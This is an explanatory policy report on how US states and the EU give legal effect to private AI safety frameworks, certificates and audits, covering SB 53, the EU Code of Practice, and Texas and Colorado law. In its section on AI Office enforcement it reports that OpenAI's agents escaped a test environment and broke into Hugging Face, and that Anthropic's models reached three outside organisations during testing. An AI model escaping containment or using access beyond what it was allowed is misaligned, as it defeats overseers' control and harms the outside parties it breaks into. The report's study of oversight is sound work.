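# When governments rely on private AI safety frameworks, ratings and certificates

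## Who sets the standard, who checks it, and what the law makes of it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write many of the safety rules they follow. They decide which dangers to test for, run most of the tests and publish documents about the results. Other private organisations grade the developers, certify their management practices or examine their claims. Legislatures, regulators, courts and government buyers increasingly rely on this work, meaning that they give legal or commercial effect to private safety judgements or standards. For example, a developer that follows a recognised framework may gain a defence in a lawsuit, satisfy one statute by following another set of rules, or qualify to bid for a public contract.

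Governments rely on private parties largely because they lack staff and access to the models, and because they move too slowly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, that proper checking requires sustained access to unpublished model details and internal company processes, and that developers change their systems faster than agencies adapt. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) by agreement with developers. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That gap suggests that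 some of the shortage comes from a choice about funding. The center also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes California's version of the arrangement as "trust but verify", meaning that the state draws on industry's expertise and sets up independent ways to check companies' claims. Brundage and colleagues likewise want private auditors under public supervision, and warn that audits without it could become "compliance theater". Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in the use of private auditors.

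### What private parties produce

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others have comparable policies. The developer chooses the risks, thresholds and responses, and can revise all of them.

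A safety rating is a grade or level for a developer or a model. It can come from an outside organisation or from the developer itself, so anyone who sees only the grade needs to find out who awarded it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awards letter grades to AI companies in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI assigns capability levels to its own models under its Preparedness Framework.

Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. ISO describes it as requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation handles AI. Anthropic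 obtained a certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The certifier looks at how the organisation manages AI, so the certificate is poor evidence of whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer did what a standard, a law or its own framework requires. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, but they place it on the lowest of four levels of assurance, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet audit at that level. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, which is a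 reason for some caution about calling the review a real audit.

Self-attestation is a developer's own statement that it complies, with no outside check. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This disclosure is a self-attestation unless someone else verifies it.

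Designation means that a public body has approved a private organisation to certify or audit. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities approve "notified bodies" to assess certain high-risk systems. Anthropic has proposed something similar for the United States. Its draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review the largest developers and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Registration would count as designation only if the department first decided who was fit to evaluate.

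Accreditation bodies can check certifiers even where no AI statute requires it. BSI says on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that it was the first certifier that UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, accredited for that standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers how certifiers plan their audits, renew certificates and suspend or withdraw them, according to the standards seller iTeh.

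### Three separate questions

These products raise three questions: who wrote the standard, who checks that a developer meets it, and what legal effect follows. Answering one does not settle the others, though people often treat all three as a single question.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would give developers a safe harbour (a rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions) against product-liability suits. As Fryc describes them, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the state attorney general, including the results of its own adversarial tests. Industry practice would set the standard and the developer would supply much of the evidence of compliance, yet it would gain substantial protection in court.

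A demanding check can also have no legal effect. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory could skip the outside audit without breaking any law, or undergo a demanding one without gaining legal protection.

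### Legal effects, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a developer called Larkfield publishes a safety framework promising to test each new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold. Larkfield then releases a model that a criminal uses to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues Larkfield, and the state attorney general opens an inquiry. How much the framework helps Larkfield depends on its legal effect.

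At the weakest level, the framework is a factor that an official may consider. The attorney general can treat it as a sign of good faith when deciding whether to bring a case or how large a penalty to seek, but she can also ignore it, and Larkfield has no right to complain if she does. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts well before they become formal requirements.

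To prove negligence in court, the hospital must show that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, and either side may use the framework as evidence of what reasonable care was. Fryc quotes a South Carolina decision, in a case against a school district, that called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative", and a federal ruling from Florida, in a case against a cruise line, that admitted advisory guidelines as relevant though "not conclusive". Larkfield can cite the tests it ran, and the hospital can cite any that Larkfield promised but skipped. The judge or jury may find the company careless even if it kept every promise.

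Fryc goes further and suggests that following established standards can decide most strict-liability cases, in which the claimant need not prove carelessness. That seems too strong, because a minority of states do not consider industry standards in such cases. Fryc also cites rulings on punitive damages in which following industry standards did not protect a manufacturer that knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn of it.

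A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof, because a court takes something as true until the other side proves otherwise. If Larkfield showed that it had followed its framework, the court would accept that it had taken reasonable care, and the hospital would have to prove that it had not. That could be difficult if the hospital had no inside knowledge of Larkfield's testing. Washington State's HB 2157, a bill on automated decision-making, would give a presumption of this kind to deployers, the companies that use AI systems. To qualify, deployers would need risk management that conforms to ISO standards, to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, or to something similarly rigorous.

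An affirmative defence can defeat the hospital's claim, or reduce what it recovers, even if the hospital proves its whole case. Larkfield must prove the facts that make up the defence, for instance that it followed a recognised framework at the relevant time. Texas ties an affirmative defence to compliance with NIST's framework or another nationally or internationally recognised one. The defence ranks above the presumption because of its effect on a claim if it succeeds, but it may be harder to obtain, and a developer with poor records might well prefer the presumption.

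Under deemed compliance, which works without a lawsuit, a law treats a developer as obeying it if the developer follows a named outside framework. Suppose the state's AI testing law does this. The attorney general would examine whether Larkfield followed the framework, and if it did, she could not penalise it for failing to run the state's own tests. California's SB 53 allows a similar arrangement for incident reporting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not automatically count as compliance.

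A full exemption takes Larkfield outside the testing law. If Larkfield later drops the framework, it still has no duty under that law unless the legislature made the exemption conditional on following the framework. Under deemed compliance, by contrast, the state's ordinary tests would apply again as soon as Larkfield dropped the framework, and it would break the law if it had not run them. Even a full exemption would not necessarily end the hospital's lawsuit, because a legislature can remove a regulatory duty without barring private claims.

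A government deciding who may sell to it is acting as a buyer, so eligibility to sell has no place in this order. Suppose a public health agency accepts bids only from developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Larkfield has a framework but no certificate, so it cannot bid, though it has broken no rule and owes no penalty. Obtaining the certificate and winning the contract would not affect the hospital's claim against it. A buyer can also demand more than the law requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

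### Duties to publish and standards copied into law

A law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework does not approve the framework's contents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency and safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. If the law required only publication, Larkfield could comply with a thin framework, but doing so would not protect it from the hospital's claim.

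A government also relies on a private framework when it enforces one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design suitable practices while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to words the company wrote, but it adds to the company's duties, whereas most of the disputed proposals use private standards to reduce a developer's duties or liability.

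A legislature can also copy a private standard into binding law. Every company within the law's scope must then follow the standard and can't opt out by giving up a benefit. Colorado's original AI Act came close to this by requiring deployers to align their risk management with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. It also offered an affirmative defence. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) explains that a state working group later removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, and that the statute is now the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act.

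Phrases such as "another recognised framework" require somebody to decide which frameworks count. A New York bill, S 1169, would give that power to the state attorney general, but Fryc finds that most bills don't specify who decides. A developer may then learn whether its chosen framework qualifies only when a court rules on it, after harm has occurred.

### The NIST framework as a test case

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has features of both public and private rules. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and released it in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) sets out four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities at every stage. In "map", "measure" and "manage",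 which apply to particular systems, the organisation identifies the context and the risks, assesses them, and acts on them. Its use is voluntary, and NIST intends it for organisations of any size in any sector.

A public body wrote the framework, but nobody routinely checks that companies meet it. A company that says it does is vouching for itself unless it hires an assessor. The framework has no legal effect of its own. Texas gave it legal effect by statute, and a court can give it a weaker effect by admitting it as evidence.

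The Texas defence uses a public standard, but the developer makes the first judgement of whether it complied. A state that accepted that judgement without its own check would be relying on the developer's word. By contrast, a private body wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and an outside certifier can confirm that a company meets it. A statute that names the two standards as alternatives, as Colorado's did, treats a standard with an established system of certificates as equal to one without.

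A standard written by a government agency is also exposed to political change. NIST is revising the framework, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Where a state statute refers to the latest version of the framework, such edits could change what a developer must prove in that state's courts without a vote by its legislature.

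## When following one framework counts as obeying another law

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

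Lehane wanted a very broad form of deemed compliance. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, signed the Code in Brussels, California would treat it as obeying the state's own rules on frontier models. The attorney general could enforce those rules only against developers that had joined neither scheme.

Deemed compliance is easy to confuse with presumption of conformity and with federal preemption. Under presumption of conformity, EU authorities assume that a product that meets a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but they can still show that it does not. Under federal preemption, federal law overrides a state rule whatever the developer does. If Congress preempted California's rules, Larkfield would be free of them even if it had never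 tested a model.

Under deemed compliance, the state's rule stays in force and the developer has to do something to satisfy it, so the legislature must decide what is enough. Lehane treated a signature as enough, and neither his letter nor the summary that OpenAI (2025) published the next day made the benefit depend on keeping the promises that came with the signature.

### The case for OpenAI's proposal, and the objections

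The proposal makes sense only if the other schemes require roughly what California wanted. Lehane wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. SB 53 covers much the same risks.

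The two regimes differ more in who receives the information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says that SB 53 makes developers publish details about their models, whereas similar duties in the EU's AI Act require disclosure to regulators. A document held by regulators in Brussels would do little to show Californians how a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release. The CAISI agreement overlaps even less with SB 53. By Lehane's description, OpenAI had agreed to evaluations of "national security-related capabilities", which don't give the public a safety framework to read or protect an employee who reports a danger.

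Lehane also treated joining a scheme as a serious commitment. He cited OpenAI's record, though at the time the company had only said it intended to sign the Code. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a pseudonymous critic, nomadsvagabonds, objects that the Code is voluntary, so California would be giving up its powers in return for a promise and would keep fewer means of enforcement than the EU had kept for itself. Several passages that the critic presents as quotations do not appear in Lehane's letter, so parts of the rebuttal respond to things he did not write, but the objection about enforcement does apply to what he asked for.

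The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it and then does nothing risks a fine under the AI Act, which is binding. That threat was weak in August 2025, because the Commission could not impose such fines until August 2026. For a year, California would have excused developers by relying on a European regime under which the Commission could not yet fine them. No comparable statute backed the agreement with CAISI.

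Lehane's best argument was that national bodies can carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. nomadsvagabonds accepts that California should not run its own tests for classified biological threats. But the state does not need classified information to make a company publish its framework, to receive reports of accidents or to protect whistleblowers. The results of CAISI's tests may also stay secret, and California cannot enforce them. The Code is a set of commitments, and somebody else has to check whether signatories keep them.

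An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Nomadsvagabonds reports that legislators removed this requirement at the end of August. The removal weakened Lehane's complaint about duplicated reviews, since the state would no longer order any, but it strengthened his claim that serious testing would have to happen elsewhere.

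nomadsvagabonds separates harmonisation from substitution. Governments harmonise when they align definitions and cut duplicated paperwork while each keeps its own power to enforce. They substitute when compliance with one regime replaces compliance with another. Lehane wrote about harmonising and asked for substitution. There is still a good case for substitution where two regimes demand the same information for the same purpose. A company dealing with a dangerous failure should not have to spend its first hours filling in several versions of one report. This is the part of the idea that California adopted.

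### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The law's main duty is publication. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things:

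- how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No provision exempts a developer that has signed the EU Code or reached an agreement with CAISI from these duties.

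SB 53's clause on deemed compliance covers only the section on critical safety incidents. Ordinarily, a developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count.

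Under the alternative, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must contain incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter ones, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The statute requires both conditions, although a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) joins them with "or". The firm also reads the clause as covering only incident reporting. A developer that wants to use the designated document declares its intention to the Office, and California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

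Suppose the Office designates a federal guidance document and Larkfield makes its declaration. If Larkfield then misses a deadline in the federal document, it breaks California law, even if the federal government meant its guidance to be optional. This lasts until Larkfield revokes its declaration or the Office withdraws the designation. The Office must withdraw it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. The declaration applies only to the incident-reporting section of California's law, so Larkfield must still publish its framework and meet any duties it has under New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

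This meets very little of Lehane's request. The Office cannot designate the EU Code, because it is not a federal document. It also cannot designate an agreement between OpenAI and CAISI, because that is not a law, regulation or guidance document, although CAISI could in principle write guidance on incidents that qualified. A public office decides which federal rule is equivalent, and the developer gets the benefit only for what it actually does.

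However, the clause has a weakness, because the federal document does not have to require developers to report to California. Larkfield could report only to Washington, and the Office of Emergency Services might never see the report. From January 2027 the Office must publish aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and this could leave out incidents that developers reported only to the federal government. The legislature could have avoided this by requiring developers to send the Office a copy of their federal reports.

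SB 53 also overrides local ordinances adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. An ordinary testing agreement would rarely create such a conflict, since a company can let CAISI test its model and still publish its framework.

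Under the law, a developer also meets the duty to publish a transparency report if the same information appears in a longer document, such as the system card that companies often release with a model. Nobody loses anything, because the public can still read the same facts. This is harmonisation as nomadsvagabonds uses the word.

A breach can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

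### How a developer uses the EU Code

The EU's arrangement is looser than deemed compliance. The AI Act imposes duties on "providers", meaning companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Under Article 53, all providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

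Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code for general-purpose AI in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) say what a provider can do with it. Until a harmonised standard exists, the provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. If Larkfield were building one of the most advanced models for the European market, it would go through roughly these steps:

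1. It notifies the Commission that it is developing such a model.
2. It signs the Code, which commits it to write a safety and security framework and to assess the model against it.
3. It gives the framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
4. The AI Office checks whether Larkfield has done what the Code requires, and asks questions or demands changes if it has not.

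Signing changes how the AI Office supervises a company. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. It also promised them "reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways, as Verdict's *EU introduces code of practice for general-purpose AI* reports. Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because under Article 101 the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The maximum is the same for everyone: €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm.

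A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now seems to expect providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw these requests from the recipients' side. If he is right, the AI Office now uses the Code to assess even companies that refused to sign it.

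A harmonised standard would have a stronger legal effect than the Code, because it would give providers that meet it a presumption of conformity. A provider that relies on the Code can only offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission can find inadequate. Harmonised standards also come about differently from the Code. Companies take a large part in the bodies that write them, and a standard gains its legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. No outside certifier needs to confirm that a provider meets the standard, so the presumption could rest largely on the provider's own assessment.

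Most leading developers chose the Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds Microsoft. In the summer of 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but that figure does not measure support for this one.

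### What the AI Office has checked since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says they would continue after the powers took effect. If talks are not enough, the AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, issue fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was recruiting 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

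The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. The AI Office sent questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market.

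*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found those documents insufficient, though Constantin's outlet had not verified it. If the report is accurate, it is the clearest sign so far that the AI Office looks beyond the documents signatories choose to send.

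By then OpenAI and Anthropic had become the main test of the regime. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the Code. On 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions about the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. They also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

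Virkkunen's account shows how much the AI Office depends on the companies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A supervisor can't learn from incident reports what the developer has failed to notice.

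KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the AI Office had questioned signatories in some detail but had not fined either company. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

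Whether the Act applies to these incidents is also disputed. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies may well contest either reading in court.

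This matters for Lehane's claim that the regimes are similar. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to address risks from models they use internally, and to send California regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. If the lawyers' reading of the EU exemption is right, a state that accepted the EU regime in place of its own would lose some of that protection. If California had adopted Lehane's proposal in full, it would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic as compliant in autumn 2026 because they had signed the Code, while the Commission was still trying to find out whether they had met the duties behind it.

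### A signatory with weak thresholds

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code and submits a framework that commits it to withhold a model only if it can disable a country's power grid without human help. Larkfield tests its new model, finds that it falls well short of this, and releases it. The model can still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Larkfield has kept every promise in its framework, but the framework sets the threshold for withholding a model too high.

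Under Lehane's proposal, California would have no reason to read the framework, since the signature alone would make Larkfield compliant. Under SB 53 as enacted, Larkfield has to publish the threshold, so researchers, journalists and customers can criticise it. The attorney general could act if Larkfield misled the public or broke its own rules. She would struggle to penalise it just for choosing a high threshold, because the statute requires a description of how the company sets its thresholds and doesn't fix a minimum. She might argue that Larkfield's threshold is useless for identifying catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a break-in at one hospital would probably not support her argument.

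The AI Office can do more, because Article 55 of the Act requires Larkfield to assess and reduce systemic risk, and signing the Code does not remove that duty. The AI Office can ask why Larkfield chose that threshold, test the model itself and order stronger safeguards. It could also refuse to reduce a fine for a company whose commitments required so little of it.

Whether it would do so is less certain. Under the Code, signatories define their own levels of risk and justify them. An official who checks only whether Larkfield has a framework, has explained it and followed it may find the file complete. To reject the threshold, the AI Office would need its own view of how much help with hacking is too much, and test results showing that the model exceeds it.

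If a harmonised standard set a specific limit on what a model may be able to do, Larkfield could no longer choose its own. If the standard only described a process for setting limits, Larkfield could follow the process, keep its weak threshold and gain a presumption of conformity that the AI Office would have to overcome.

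## Frameworks as a defence in court

The hospital that suffered a break-in with the help of Larkfield's model would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. Duty: Larkfield had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming the hospital.
2. Breach: Larkfield failed to take that care.
3. Causation: the failure led to the break-in.
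4. Harm: the hospital suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

Larkfield would contest duty and causation whatever framework it followed. It never dealt with the hospital, a criminal chose the target, and he might have broken in with another company's model. A framework matters mainly for breach, because the court has to compare Larkfield's conduct with that of a reasonably careful developer.

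American judges sometimes make that comparison with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, written as B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an extra cyberattack test costs $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless even if no framework calls for it.

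### Four ways a framework can enter the case

A legislature can leave this inquiry alone or let a framework cut it short.

| Role of the framework | What Larkfield must show | What the hospital must show |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | Nothing, though it will want to show that it followed the framework | All four elements |
| Rebuttable presumption | The facts that trigger the presumption, usually that it followed the framework | All four elements, with enough evidence on breach to overcome the presumption |
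| Affirmative defence | Every condition of the defence | All four elements, and then weaknesses in Larkfield's evidence for the defence |
| Immunity | Normally, that it meets the conditions | That an exception applies, such as recklessness |

A presumption of reasonable care helps Larkfield less than it seems to, because the hospital has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption helps a company more where the law would otherwise require the company to prove that it was careful. Some presumptions disappear as soon as the other side produces credible evidence against them, and others stand until the other side disproves them. If the statute doesn't specify which kind it creates, the courts have to decide.

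An affirmative defence and an immunity differ mostly in timing. A court can often dismiss a case on grounds of immunity before the claimant has seen the company's internal documents, while an affirmative defence usually requires evidence about what the company did.

### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act became law on 22 June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The text in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) shows that the Act's framework defence is narrower than Fryc's account suggests.

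The Act mostly bans intentional misconduct, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and confirms this in writing. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

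A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing
- by following a state agency's guidelines
- through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile (a companion to the main framework) or another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

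The framework therefore matters only for the last of these. This clause protects a company only if it notices its own violation, so following NIST's profile perfectly isn't enough. A company that finds the violation through testing is protected without following any framework. The clause doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it finds. It also doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, though a court would probably put it on the company.

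The Act separately presumes that everyone used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", whether or not they follow a framework. This seems to add little, because the bans depend mostly on intent and none expressly requires reasonable care.

Nobody is responsible for deciding in advance which other frameworks count as recognised. The attorney general would first judge this when deciding whether to sue, and a court would make the final decision. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand information, much of it only "high-level" descriptions of the system, and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

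Private parties cannot sue under the Act, and its defence applies only in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. (State licensing agencies can add sanctions after a court has found a violation, if the attorney general recommends it.) Larkfield therefore could not use the defence against the hospital, but it could still offer its compliance with NIST's profile as evidence of reasonable care.

### Colorado

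Colorado's 2024 Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they met their duties under the Act and any rules the attorney general added. The presumption thus depended on public rules, but the Act brought in private standards by requiring deployers to follow a recognised framework.

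The affirmative defence depended on private standards more directly. As the Colorado General Assembly (2024) drafted it, a company had to discover a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and cure it. It also had to comply with one of the following:

- the latest version of the NIST framework together with ISO/IEC 42001
- another nationally or internationally recognised framework, if that framework was at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements
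- a framework that the attorney general had designated.

This defence was much stricter than the Texas clause. The company had to fix the problem, and it had to follow a framework however it had found the violation. It had to prove this to the attorney general, who could also make rules on how to recognise other frameworks. As in Texas, only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and both the presumption and the defence applied only in cases the attorney general brought.

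No court ever applied either of them. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the governor and others called for changes as soon as the bill became law, and the legislature tried twice to reform it, then delayed the Act until 30 June 2026. One proposed amendment, listed in a table on the Colorado General Assembly's website, would have "deemed" developers to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general could not have rebutted this. The legislature instead replaced the whole Act before it took effect, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

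Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). x.AI had challenged the 2024 Act as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

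The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no defence for following a framework. Developers must give deployers documentation about their systems, and deployers must notify people about automated decisions and offer them corrections and human review. Complying with the new law is expressly no defence to a breach of any other law. People can still sue for discrimination under existing statutes, and a court then divides the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

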